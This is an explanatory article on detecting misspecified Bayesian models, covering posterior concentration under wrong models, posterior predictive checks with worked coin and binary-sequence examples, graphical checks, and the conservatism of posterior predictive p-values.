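# Detecting a misspecified Bayesian model with posterior predictive checks and prior-data conflict tests

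## Why a posterior cannot show that its own model is wrong

Bayesian inference describes uncertainty about an unknown quantity with a probability distribution and updates that distribution as data arrive. Thomas Bayes worked out the updating rule in the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace extended it across the sciences, and computers made it practical for large models from the late twentieth century on. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) lists medicine, economics, political science and artificial intelligence among the fields that use it.

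Every Bayesian analysis starts from a model, a set of assumptions about how the data came about. Model checking assesses whether those assumptions hold well enough for the purpose at hand. It needs separate methods because the posterior distribution can look equally tidy whether the model is good or bad.

### The parts of a Bayesian model

Write $\theta$ for the unknown quantity, which may be a number (a parameter) or just a label for one of several hypotheses, and $y$ for the data. A Bayesian model consists of a prior and a likelihood. The prior $p(\theta)$ gives the probability of each value of $\theta$ before any data. The likelihood $p(y\mid\theta)$ gives the probability of each possible dataset if that value of $\theta$ is the true one. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each $\theta$ once the data are in:

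$$p(\theta\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

The denominator is a distribution in its own right, the prior predictive distribution:

$$p(y)=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The integral is a weighted average, and for a short list of hypotheses it is a plain sum. To simulate from it, one draws a $\theta$ from the prior and then draws a dataset from the likelihood at that $\theta$. The same recipe with the posterior in place of the prior yields the posterior predictive distribution of new data $y^*$:

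$$p(y^*\mid y)=\int p(y^*\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta$$

This formula assumes that old and new data are independent of each other once $\theta$ is fixed.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model as correctly specified if some value of $\theta$ gives exactly the distribution that produced the data, and misspecified if no value does. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) also counts problems with the prior as misspecification. This wider definition is the useful one for checking a model, because the posterior depends on both the prior and the likelihood.

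### Eighteen heads in twenty tosses

A model of a coin allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.6, and gives them equal prior probability. Twenty tosses of the coin give 18 heads.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each tail by 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. The odds therefore end at $3^{18}\times(1/2)^2$, or about 97 million to one, and the posterior probability of 0.6 exceeds 0.9999999. Yet a coin with heads probability 0.6 gives 18 or more heads in only about one in 280 runs of twenty tosses.

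Suppose a model allows a coin's probability of heads to be only 0.6 or 0.2, and 20 tosses give exactly 18 heads. That result has a probability of about 3 in 1,000 under 0.6 and about 3 in 100 billion under 0.2, but Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these probabilities to update the prior odds. The absolute improbability of the data appears only in the denominator $p(y)$, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1 however small it is. A small $p(y)$ does not by itself show that the model is wrong, because any particular sequence of 20 tosses has a tiny probability under any reasonable model. Checking the model requires comparing the observed data with the data the model would ordinarily generate.

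One answer to that question is 0.004. This is a p-value, the probability, calculated as if the model were right, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) calls a p-value genuine if it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the model is right. An analyst who raises an alarm whenever a genuine p-value is below 0.05 will therefore raise a false alarm one time in twenty when the model is right.

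Power is the probability of an alarm when the model is wrong, and it depends on how the model is wrong. Suppose the analyst decides in advance to raise an alarm at 17 or more heads. If the coin's probability of heads is 0.6, the false alarm rate is 1.6 per cent. If the true probability is 0.9, the power is 87 per cent, but if it is 0.7, the power is only 11 per cent. If it is 0.4, which the model leaves out just as it does 0.9, the alarm goes off only about once in 20,000 experiments, because the test looks for too many heads rather than too few.

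Suppose we add a third hypothesis, that the probability of heads is 0.9, and give each of the three a prior probability of one third. With the same twenty tosses, the posterior for the 0.6 hypothesis falls from 0.99999999 to about 0.01, and the 0.9 hypothesis gets nearly all the rest. The earlier posterior was close to 1 because it compared 0.6 only with 0.2.

### More data make the posterior surer

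It is natural to hope that a longer run of tosses would expose the problem. To see why the posterior gives no such warning one needs a measure of how far a hypothesis lies from the truth. Let $q$ be the distribution that the data actually come from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to hypothesis $\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y\mid\theta)}$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. It is the average shortfall, per observation, in the log probability of the data under $\theta$ compared with their log probability under the truth. It is zero if the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise.

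Suppose the coin's true heads probability is 0.9. The divergence is then 0.226 to the hypothesis 0.6 and 1.146 to the hypothesis 0.2, in natural logarithms. By the law of large numbers, the log of the likelihood ratio divided by the number of tosses converges to their difference, about 0.919, so the odds for 0.6 grow by a factor of about 2.5 per toss. Judging the model requires the distance from the truth to the best available hypothesis, 0.226, which can't be recovered from the odds because they depend only on the difference. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior concentrates on 0.6 even as the evidence of misfit grows. After 200 tosses with 180 heads, the odds for 0.6 are near $10^{80}$ to one, while the chance of so many heads from a coin with heads probability 0.6 is below one in $10^{20}$.

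This behaviour is general. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior of a wrong model ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved for a very broad class of models that it concentrates near the points of smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the approximate form. Up to a normalising constant,

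$$p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\approx p(\theta)\,e^{-n\,(d(\theta)-d^*)}$$

where $d(\theta)$ is the divergence per observation and $d^*$ is its smallest value among the hypotheses that the prior allows. Every hypothesis worse than the best one loses weight exponentially fast, and subtracting $d^*$ removes the absolute misfit, as in the coin example. For a finite list of hypotheses the conditions are mild: Sosa and colleagues require finite divergences, a unique minimum and some prior weight on every hypothesis. Richer models need more, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition on the prior does not suffice.

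The hypothesis that is closest in this sense can still predict poorly. If the true heads probability is 0.4, the two-hypothesis model starts with exactly the right probability of heads on the next toss, $\tfrac12\times0.2+\tfrac12\times0.6=0.4$. But the divergence to 0.6 (0.081) is a little smaller than the divergence to 0.2 (0.105), so over tens of thousands of tosses the posterior concentrates on 0.6 and the prediction gets worse, moving from 0.4 to 0.6. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) calls this kind of misspecification non-trivial: a mixture of hypotheses predicts better than any single one, but the ordinary posterior concentrates on one.

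Two wrong hypotheses can also be equally far from the truth. If a coin is fair and the hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6, the log odds between them follow a random walk. Getting 100 more heads than tails in 10,000 tosses is not unusual, yet it produces odds of more than $10^{17}$ to one for 0.6. A later run of tails can produce odds just as extreme for 0.4. An analyst who looked at any one moment would usually see near-certainty in one of the two. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles, and Gelman and Shalizi note that when several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the posterior can alternate between them forever.

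### Three failures that look alike

A narrow posterior in the wrong place may come from a wrong likelihood, a badly placed prior, or an error in computing a sound posterior. The output can be the same in all three cases, but the fixes are very different.

A wrong likelihood misdescribes how the data arise. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, in the user's guide to the statistical software Stan, fits a Poisson model to counts with mean 5 and standard deviation about 5.5. A Poisson distribution has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean, here about 2.2, so no parameter value can match both the mean and the standard deviation of the counts. The posterior still gives the correct mean, but its width is wrong. With $n$ counts, its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{5/n}$, whereas the standard deviation of the sample mean across datasets is about $\sqrt{30/n}$. A nominal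 95 per cent interval therefore contains the true mean only about 58 per cent of the time. More data generally do not help, and here the coverage is the same for a million counts as for a thousand. Jewson describes the general pattern, in which the posterior's width comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood and matches the real sampling variation only if the model is right.

A misspecified model does not always make the posterior overconfident. In a reconstruction of a velocity field from sensor readings, *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) found that the standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors but, in the middle of the field, wider than an alternative designed for prediction. Widening every interval is therefore not enough to fix the problem.

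A badly placed prior is a different problem, because the likelihood can still be correct. Suppose the coin model now includes 0.9 with a prior probability of one in a million, and splits the rest between 0.2 and 0.6. After 18 heads in 20 tosses, the posterior still gives 0.6 a probability of 0.9998, much as before, but now more tosses can correct the error. If heads keep coming at a rate of nine in ten, the odds between 0.9 and 0.6 are level after about 58 tosses, and after 100 they exceed 10,000 to one in favour of 0.9. *Simulation-based Inference for Cardiovascular Models* (2023), whose prior represents a healthy population, makes the same point about patients. A misplaced prior stops mattering if it at least covers the real population, or if each observation carries a lot of information about the parameter. Data cannot correct a prior weight only when it is exactly zero. The original two-hypothesis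 coin model can be described either as lacking a hypothesis or as having a prior over all heads probabilities that gives 0.9 no weight.

A prior that looks harmless can also be wrong. Stan's guide puts a very flat, supposedly uninformative prior on football teams' scoring rates and simulates twenty results for one fixture. The margin exceeds 100 goals in nineteen of them and 20,000 in several.

The remaining case is faulty computation. For most models the integral in the denominator has no exact solution, so software approximates the posterior, commonly by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method takes a random walk through the parameter values that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. If the walk stops before it has reached an important region, the output omits that region but still looks like a well-behaved distribution. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020)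 therefore treats checking that the algorithm worked correctly as a task alongside fitting the model.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library that trains neural networks to output posteriors, contrasts these networks with samplers. A converged sampler returns the exact posterior of the assumed model, even if that model describes reality poorly. A neural network given data unlike its training simulations may return something that is not the posterior of any model, in which case the reported uncertainty lacks even the limited meaning it has under a wrong model.

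A failed check does not identify what caused the failure. Hjort and colleagues argue that common posterior predictive checks are best understood as tests of the prior and likelihood together. A bug in the sampler can also make a check fail.

### Assuming that the truth is in the model

How much this matters depends on an often unstated assumption about whether the true model is among those the analyst has listed. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith named three cases in 1994, which *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) restates. In an M-closed problem, one of the listed models generated the data, though nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, the true model is not on the list, but the analyst can describe a fuller model that stands in for it. In an M-open problem, the true model is also not on the list, and the analyst has no such stand-in and must work with the list anyway.

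Under the M-closed assumption, inference only has to rank the hypotheses. Kelly and colleagues note that Bayesian inference is then the uniquely optimal method for making decisions, given suitable priors and enough computing power. Someone who knows for certain that a mint makes only coins with a 0.2 or 0.6 probability of heads should conclude from 18 heads that the coin is a 0.6 coin. They should attribute the p-value of 0.004 to luck, since a 0.6 coin gives a result this extreme in about one run in 280.

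Without that certainty, 18 heads is a reason to doubt the list. Gelman and Shalizi hold that applied statisticians are nearly always in this position, because most do not believe their models are true and so give the whole set of hypotheses a prior probability of 0, while their calculations set it to 1. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports the same tension as the main objection to averaging over models that one knows to be false. Calculating the posterior cannot reveal the discrepancy. A theorem of Joseph Doob guarantees that a Bayesian's posterior will converge on the truth with probability 1, but that probability is calculated under the prior. If the truth is missing from the hypotheses, the datasets on which convergence fails have prior probability zero, so the guarantee still holds under the model.

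One repair is to add a "none of the above" hypothesis, but Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for it. Suppose this hypothesis treats every heads probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and has a prior probability of 1 per cent. After the 18 heads, its posterior probability is about 24 per cent, so it helps somewhat in this example. But that figure depends on the likelihood chosen for it, and Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding such a hypothesis generally changes the posterior substantially. The enlarged model also still assumes independent tosses, so it excludes a coin whose heads come in streaks, just as the old model did.

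There is a way to justify the posterior without pretending that the model is true. Jewson reviews a result by which the posterior is the distribution $r(\theta)$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[-\log p(y\mid\theta)\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(r(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

a sum of two penalties, for fitting the data badly and for straying from the prior. This makes the posterior a sensible compromise in an M-open problem. It does not make it a good one, because the minimum exists however bad the best available fit may be. The value of that minimum is $-\log p(y)$, the quantity that normalisation discards. For Gelman and Shalizi the conclusion is that the check must come from outside the updating rule, by comparing the data with simulations from the fitted model, though statisticians disagree about whether a consistent Bayesian may do this.

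The same limits apply to AI systems meant to report Bayesian posteriors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such proposal, the Scientist AI predictor. It acknowledges that the target posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and that limited computing power keeps the network's output from fully matching that posterior. A user who receives a probability of 0.9999999 from such a system cannot tell from the number alone whether it results from strong evidence or from a missing hypothesis.

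## Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the observed data with datasets simulated from the fitted model. If the observed data have a feature that almost none of the simulated datasets share, the model fails to account for that feature. The check requires only the ability to simulate from the fitted model, so it can be done without specifying an alternative model.

### From Box to Gelman

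The statistician George Box, in *Science and Statistics* (1976), described research as a loop in which a scientist fits a model, criticises it in the light of the data and revises it. All models are wrong, he argued, so the critic should look for what is importantly wrong. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) he gave this criticism a Bayesian form. The joint distribution of data and parameters splits into two factors,

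$$p(y,\theta)=p(\theta\mid y)\,p(y)$$

and Box used the posterior for estimation and the prior predictive distribution for criticism. Since a small $p(y)$ means little by itself, he compared it with the values that $p$ takes on datasets simulated from the model. If $y^{\text{rep}}$ is a replicated dataset drawn from the prior predictive distribution, his measure is

$$\Pr\big(p(y^{\text{rep}})\le p(y)\big)$$

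and a very small value casts doubt on the model. The same comparison works for any other summary of the data. It tests the prior along with the likelihood.

In 1967, Irwin Guttman proposed comparing the observed data with the posterior predictive distribution. In *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) credit him with introducing the idea, and Donald Rubin with applying it in 1981 and defining it formally in 1984. Rubin's definition covers summaries computed from the data alone, and the 1996 paper extended it to discrepancies that also depend on the parameters.

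Gelman and colleagues show how much the reference distribution matters with an example of 100 observations from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. The prior for the mean is uniform between −100,000 and 100,000, so the data alone effectively determine the posterior. The observations average 5.1, and their largest absolute value is 8.1. Of 1,000 datasets replicated from the posterior, 149 had a larger maximum absolute value, so 8.1 is not surprising. Nearly all datasets replicated from the prior have a maximum in the thousands or more, which makes 8.1 look absurdly small. Gelman and colleagues interpret the posterior version as treating the prior as an outmoded first guess, and Box's version as treating it as a true description of a population. Box's version also cannot be used with an improper prior, one that does not integrate to 1.

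### The algorithm

The replicated dataset $y^{\text{rep}}$ stands for a second run of the same experiment, with the same unknown $\theta$ behind it. The analyst decides what else stays fixed, usually the number of observations and, in a regression, the values of the predictors. For a discrepancy $T(y)$ computed from the data alone, the posterior predictive p-value is

$$p_T=\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\big)=\int \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid\theta\big)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta$$

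The probability inside the integral is the ordinary p-value for a known $\theta$, and the integral averages it over the posterior. For a discrepancy $D(y,\theta)$ that also depends on the parameters, the definition becomes

$$p_D=\Pr\big(D(y^{\text{rep}},\theta)\ge D(y,\theta)\mid y\big)$$

where both $\theta$ and $y^{\text{rep}}$ vary. A common choice of $D$ is the chi-squared discrepancy, which adds up the squared distances between the observations and their expected values, each divided by its variance:

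$$X^2(y,\theta)=\sum_i\frac{\big(y_i-\mathbb{E}[y_i\mid\theta]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y_i\mid\theta)}$$

The computation takes four steps:

1. Draw a parameter value $\theta_j$ from the posterior.
2. Simulate a replicated dataset $y^{\text{rep}}_j$ from the likelihood at $\theta_j$.
3. Compute $D(y,\theta_j)$ for the observed data and $D(y^{\text{rep}}_j,\theta_j)$ for the replicated data.
4. Repeat for many draws, and report the proportion in which the replicated value is at least as large as the observed one.

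Software that fits the model by simulation has already produced the draws for step 1, so the check takes little extra computation. The same replicated datasets can be used for any number of discrepancies. Proportions near 0 and near 1 are both signs of misfit. Near 0, the observed discrepancy is unusually large, and near 1, it is unusually small.

In a hierarchical model, the analyst has a further choice. Suppose the data are test scores from pupils in eight schools, and the model treats the schools as a sample from a wider population. The analyst can simulate new scores for the same eight schools, or draw new schools from the fitted population and simulate scores for those. Gelman and colleagues call the second option a mixed predictive replication, and recommend choosing the option that matches the hypothetical repetition of interest.

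### Three switches in twenty outcomes

Gelman and five co-authors give a small example in the third edition of the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* (2013). The data are twenty binary outcomes, in this order:

1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

In the model, the twenty binary observations are independent, with a single unknown probability $\theta$ of a 1 and a uniform prior on $\theta$. The data contain seven ones and thirteen zeros, so the posterior density is proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^{13}$, which is the Beta(8, 14) distribution, with mean 0.36.

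The outcomes come in long runs, which suggests that they depend on one another. To measure this, let $T$ be the number of switches between 0 and 1 along the sequence, so that $T(y)=3$ for the observed data. To replicate the data, one draws $\theta$ from the Beta(8, 14) posterior, generates twenty independent outcomes with that probability and counts the switches. Each of the 19 neighbouring pairs in a replication differs with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$. Averaging over the posterior gives an expected 8.4 switches, nearly three times the observed number.

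Because the worry is too few switches, the relevant tail is the lower one:

$$\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\le 3\mid y\big)\approx 0.029$$

That is the exact value, and the textbook's simulation gave 0.028. The averaging in the definition matters here because the probability of three or fewer switches depends on $\theta$. It is 0.002 at $\theta=0.5$ but 0.13 at $\theta=0.2$, where long runs of zeros are common.

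If the discrepancy is the total number of ones, the check shows no sign of misfit. The observed total is 7, and a replicated dataset contains 7 or more ones with probability 0.59. This discrepancy can hardly reveal a misfit, because the posterior for $\theta$ settles near whatever proportion of ones the data contain. Even the 18 heads in 20 tosses that cast doubt on the two-hypothesis coin model would give a probability of 0.52 under this more flexible model. The total also ignores the order of the outcomes, which contains all the evidence against independence.

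*Posterior Predictive Checking*, a set of teaching notes from the Predictive Science Lab, gives an example of the opposite failure. It tests a sequence of 50 outcomes that its author wrote by hand to imitate a fair coin. The sequence passed the check on the number of heads (p = 0.458), but it switched between heads and tails 36 times, and none of 1,000 replicated datasets had more switches. A computer-generated random sequence of the same length had 26 switches (p = 0.216). People who fake coin tosses tend to alternate too often, and checking the number of switches detects this.

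### Choosing a discrepancy

A useful discrepancy measures a feature of the data that the model's parameters were not fitted to match. Both Stan's guide and the course slides *BDA lecture 8a* recommend discrepancies that are nearly ancillary, meaning that their distribution depends little on the parameters. The slides fit a normal distribution to 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made in 1882 to find the speed of light. The normal distribution has a free variance parameter, so the variance of the replicated data matches that of the measurements, and checking it reveals nothing. The minimum is a much better discrepancy, because Newcomb's smallest measurement lies far below the minima of the replicated datasets.

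Whether a discrepancy is informative depends on the model as well as the data. In the Poisson example from Stan's guide, one parameter has to match both the mean and the spread of the counts. The mean passes with a p-value of 0.49, but no replicated dataset has a standard deviation as large as the observed one. The standard deviation is a good check for this model, although it would be a poor one for a normal model.

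The choice should also reflect what the analyst wants from the model. Gelman and colleagues describe a survey that uses a random sample to estimate a population total. Some reasonable-looking models, such as the log-normal, reproduced the sample total poorly and estimated the population total poorly, but could estimate the population median very well. An analyst who needed only the median could keep them.

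Letting the discrepancy depend on $\theta$ can also change the result of the check. One alternative to $X^2(y,\theta)$ is its minimum over all parameter values, which measures the distance from the data to the best fit. Take a linear model with 250 observations, 200 fitted parameters and a minimum of 80. If the model is right, the minimum should be about 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so 80 is three standard deviations too high. With the parameter-dependent version, the comparison has a standard deviation of 30, so the same excess is only one standard deviation. Gelman and colleagues defend this milder result, arguing that an excess of 30 is small in a dataset of 250 observations and may not harm practical conclusions. But an analyst who used the parameter-dependent version to detect misfit would miss it here.

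### Death rates among the insured

The 1996 paper applies both versions to insurance records, which list how many people held a certain policy at each age from 35 to 64 and how many died. The model assumes that deaths at each age follow a Poisson distribution and that the death rate rises with age, by at least as much each year as the year before. The prior is uniform within those constraints.

Gelman and colleagues drew death-rate curves from the posterior and simulated a new set of deaths for each, keeping the number of insured people fixed. The chi-squared discrepancy was larger for the simulated data than for the observed data in 6.3 per cent of the draws. The same comparison using the minimum discrepancy gave 10 per cent and required a separate optimisation for every simulated dataset.

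Neither figure is dramatic. Plotting the replicated death rates next to the observed ones was more informative, because it showed that the misfit was at the oldest ages, where most replicated rates were too high. The observed rate falls from about 19 deaths per 1,000 at age 61 to about 9 at age 63, which no rising curve can follow. The paper suggests that the company had probably screened out high-risk older applicants, so its customers' death rates need not have the same shape as those in the general population.

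They also ask whether the prior or the likelihood is at fault. Their analysis of linear models indicates that a bad likelihood would make the minimum more extreme, but the parameter-dependent check was the more extreme of the two. They therefore suspect the uniform prior, though they say this way of locating a fault needs further study.

### Graphical checks and revision

Plots can reveal a misfit that nobody thought to measure. The simplest method is to plot the observed data among several replicated datasets. If a viewer can easily pick out the observed data, the model has a problem. To check a particular discrepancy, the analyst can plot a histogram of its replicated values and mark the observed value. This shows how large the misfit is, which a p-value does not. The *BDA lecture 8a* slides give this as one reason analysts seldom use the p-value.

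The plot itself can mislead, however. In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn against using smoothed density curves by default, because smoothing can hide a sudden step in the distribution, a sharp limit such as zero, or a pile-up of identical values. They recommend smooth curves mainly for data known to be smooth. In many other cases they prefer a quantile dot plot, which represents the data with, say, 100 stacked dots that each stand for 1 per cent of the distribution. For counts, they suggest plotting the observed frequency of each count alongside the model's predicted range, on a square-root scale that makes rare counts visible.

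Like the total number of ones, a bar chart of observed and predicted frequencies is nearly always useless for checking a model of binary data, because even a model with a single parameter can match the overall proportion. One example is an experiment on pest control in city apartments, where the outcome is whether a trap caught any cockroaches. A model that gives every apartment the same probability and a much richer model both produce bar charts that look fine.

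A calibration plot compares the probabilities that a model assigns to an event with how often the event happened among cases with similar probabilities. The usual method groups cases into bins, but the plot can change greatly with the choice of bins. Säilynoja and colleagues instead recommend estimating the observed frequency as a curve that never falls as the predicted probability rises. In their example, the plot showed that a negative binomial model of trap counts gave probabilities of an empty trap that were not extreme enough. They then added a separate probability of catching nothing, and the new curve stayed within the range expected of a well-calibrated model.

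For continuous data, they add a numerical test. It computes the probability that the model assigns to values at or below each observation. If the predictions are well calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A plot of their cumulative distribution with a confidence band shows departures from this. They recommend predicting each observation from a fit that leaves it out, since otherwise the same data are used both to fit the model and to test it. Pareto smoothed importance sampling approximates these predictions without refitting the model each time.

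The way a model fails a check often suggests how to fix it. If the data vary more than a Poisson model allows, that suggests using a negative binomial distribution, whose variance can exceed its mean. In another example from the *BDA lecture 8a* slides, a model for the weight of mesquite bushes generates negative weights. Modelling the logarithm of the weight instead prevents this.

The natural repair to the model of the twenty binary outcomes is to let each outcome depend on the one before. Suppose the new model has an unknown probability of switching at each step, with a uniform prior. The probability of three or fewer switches in a replicated dataset is then 0.53. This value is not evidence that the new model is right, because the model has a parameter that adjusts to the number of switches. Checking the model requires a different discrepancy, such as the length of the longest run.

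### Learning how a model fails

Gelman and colleagues speak of assessing a model rather than testing it. They assume the model is wrong and ask whether it fits in the ways that matter for the problem at hand.

Gelman and colleagues treat posterior predictive p-values as measures of misfit and attach no special meaning to 5 per cent. In a study of temperament in 93 infants, they checked a model in which all the infants belong to a single group. One discrepancy gave a p-value of 2.4 per cent and another gave 5.8 per cent. Someone who rejects models at the 5 per cent level would have to explain why only the first check rejects this one. A model with two groups gave p-values of 93 and 74 per cent, but they cautioned that this does not show the model to be correct.

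They also see no need to correct for the number of checks. Skipping the correction would be a serious mistake in an accept-or-reject test, since twenty independent tests at the 5 per cent level would raise at least one false alarm 64 per cent of the time even if the model were right. If the aim is to describe a model's faults, more checks give a fuller description, but the analyst must judge which of the apparent faults are real and large enough to matter.

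Gelman and Shalizi connect this practice with the view that science advances by deriving predictions from a hypothesis and trying to refute them. They compare model checks to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's "error probes", which are procedures designed to expose a particular mistake if it is present. The psychologist John Kruschke describes a process in which the analyst changes the model and refits it until the simulated data resemble the real data closely enough for the application.

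In this approach, analysts can still reject a model. Gelman and colleagues argue that they can do so without a better one to replace it, though some statisticians hold that one never should. They compare the analyst to a consumer, who can refuse a defective product even if it is the only one on sale, and who would want to know about the defects before buying it anyway. They also ask analysts to report a model's known faults, because a fault that is harmless in one use may be serious in another.

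Accept-or-reject rules are most useful when there are too many models to inspect each one by eye. Stan's guide notes that the p-value is easy to automate in this case. But an automatic rule needs a known false alarm rate, and the guide warns that these p-values are generally not uniformly distributed even when the model is right, so the p-value cutoff generally does not equal that rate.

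## What a posterior predictive p-value means when the data are used twice

A posterior predictive check uses the observed data first to fit the model and then to test it. Fitting pulls the model's predictions towards the data, so the observed discrepancy tends to fall nearer the middle of the replicated values than it would if the data were new. When the model is right, the p-values therefore cluster around 0.5 rather than spreading evenly between 0 and 1. Statisticians call such a check conservative because a cutoff of 0.05 gives false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time, but the check also misses more real faults.

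The effect is large for the twenty binary outcomes with three switches, whose posterior predictive p-value was 0.029. An exact test is also possible, because under the model every ordering of seven ones and thirteen zeros is equally likely, whatever the value of $\theta$. Only 164 of the 77,520 orderings have three or fewer switches, which gives a p-value of 0.002. The posterior predictive p-value is more than ten times larger because the number of ones varies between replicated datasets, and those with few ones tend to have few switches.

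Berkhof, van Mechelen and Gelman (2004), in *Enhancing the performance of a posterior predictive check*, trace the conservatism to the averaging over the posterior, which moves extreme values towards the middle. They cite a 1994 result by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. If $\theta$ comes from the prior and the data from the likelihood, the p-value has mean exactly 1/2, and

$$\mathbb{E}[h(p)]\le\mathbb{E}[h(U)]$$

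for every convex function $h$, where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. This limits the false alarms. Take $h(x)=\max(2\alpha-x,\,0)$, whose expected value under the uniform distribution is $2\alpha^2$. Every p-value at or below $\alpha$ contributes at least $\alpha$ to the left-hand side, so $\Pr(p\le\alpha)\le 2\alpha$. Averaged over the prior, a nominal 5 per cent check raises a false alarm at most 10 per cent of the time.

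### The large-sample formula

Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000) worked out how conservative the check is in large samples in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*. Suppose there are $n$ independent observations and the discrepancy $T$ is approximately normal, as most averages are, with mean $\nu(\theta)$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the best-fitting parameter value, so that the fitted model predicts the value $\nu(\hat\theta)$ for $T$.

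When the model is right, the sampling error in $T$ splits into two uncorrelated parts:

$$T(y)-\nu(\theta)=\big[\nu(\hat\theta)-\nu(\theta)\big]+\big[T(y)-\nu(\hat\theta)\big]$$

The first part varies with the fitted parameters and has variance $r\sigma^2/n$, where $r$ is its share of the total variance. The second part is the gap between the observed discrepancy and the fitted prediction. Its variance is only $(1-r)\sigma^2/n$, because the fit accounts for the rest.

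The replicated values of $T$ are centred on $\nu(\hat\theta)$. They vary because each replication is a fresh sample, which contributes $\sigma^2/n$, and because the posterior is uncertain about $\theta$, which contributes another $r\sigma^2/n$. The check therefore compares a gap with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{(1-r)/n}$ against a reference distribution with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{(1+r)/n}$. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function,

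$$p_T\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(Z\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{1+r}}\right)$$

where $Z$ is standard normal when the model is right. The p-value is uniform only if $r=0$. A check with a nominal 5 per cent level raises a false alarm when $Z$ exceeds $1.645\sqrt{(1+r)/(1-r)}$. For $r=0.5$ that threshold is 2.85, which $Z$ exceeds about 0.2 per cent of the time.

The next table applies the formula to one-sided checks. Its power column gives each check's probability of detecting a fault that a calibrated check of the same discrepancy would detect 80 per cent of the time.

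| $r$ | False alarms at nominal 5% | Power | Middle 95% of p-values when the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 64% | 0.06 to 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 36% | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| 0.75 | under 0.001% | 3% | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | always 0.5 |

The last row describes a check of the sample mean under a normal model with a free mean parameter. The prior pulls the fitted mean only slightly away from the observed mean, so the p-value is about 0.5 for any data.

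A regression example shows why knowing $r$ matters. An analyst models an outcome with one predictor and checks whether a second should have been included. Robins and colleagues study a version in which $r$ is the squared correlation between the two predictors. If the predictors are uncorrelated, a p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable. If their correlation is 0.99, it corresponds to a calibrated p-value of about one in a hundred billion. Robins and colleagues compare the uncalibrated value to a temperature reported without its scale.

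Checks can also be conservative when their discrepancies depend on the parameters. For Newcomb's speed-of-light measurements under a normal model, a check on the 5th percentile has $r\approx0.53$ and a false alarm rate of about 0.16 per cent. A check of asymmetry, which compares how far the 10th and 90th percentiles lie from the mean parameter, has $r\approx0.62$ and a false alarm rate of only 0.04 per cent, even though its expected value is zero under every normal distribution.

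### Taking the discrepancy out of the fit

One remedy is to fit the model only to the information that the discrepancy leaves unused. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, proposed two p-values of this kind. The partial posterior predictive p-value replaces the posterior with

$$p(\theta\mid y\setminus T)\propto\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(T(y)\mid\theta)}$$

Dividing the posterior by the likelihood of $T$ removes $T$'s contribution to the fit. In practice, one takes ordinary posterior draws and averages their p-values with weights $1/p(T(y)\mid\theta)$. For the conditional predictive p-value, one instead estimates $\theta$ from the distribution of the data given $T$, bases the posterior on that estimate alone, and compares the data only with replications that have the same estimate.

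Robins and colleagues proved that both are uniform in large samples when the model is right, and they have the full power shown in the first row of the table. Both can be hard to compute, because there is often no formula for $p(T\mid\theta)$ and the analyst must approximate it separately for every discrepancy. Berkhof and colleagues add that the weights can become unreliable when the model is wrong, which is when the check matters most. They also show that the method can fail for discrepancies that depend on $\theta$. In one of their examples, the check rejects nearly every dataset.

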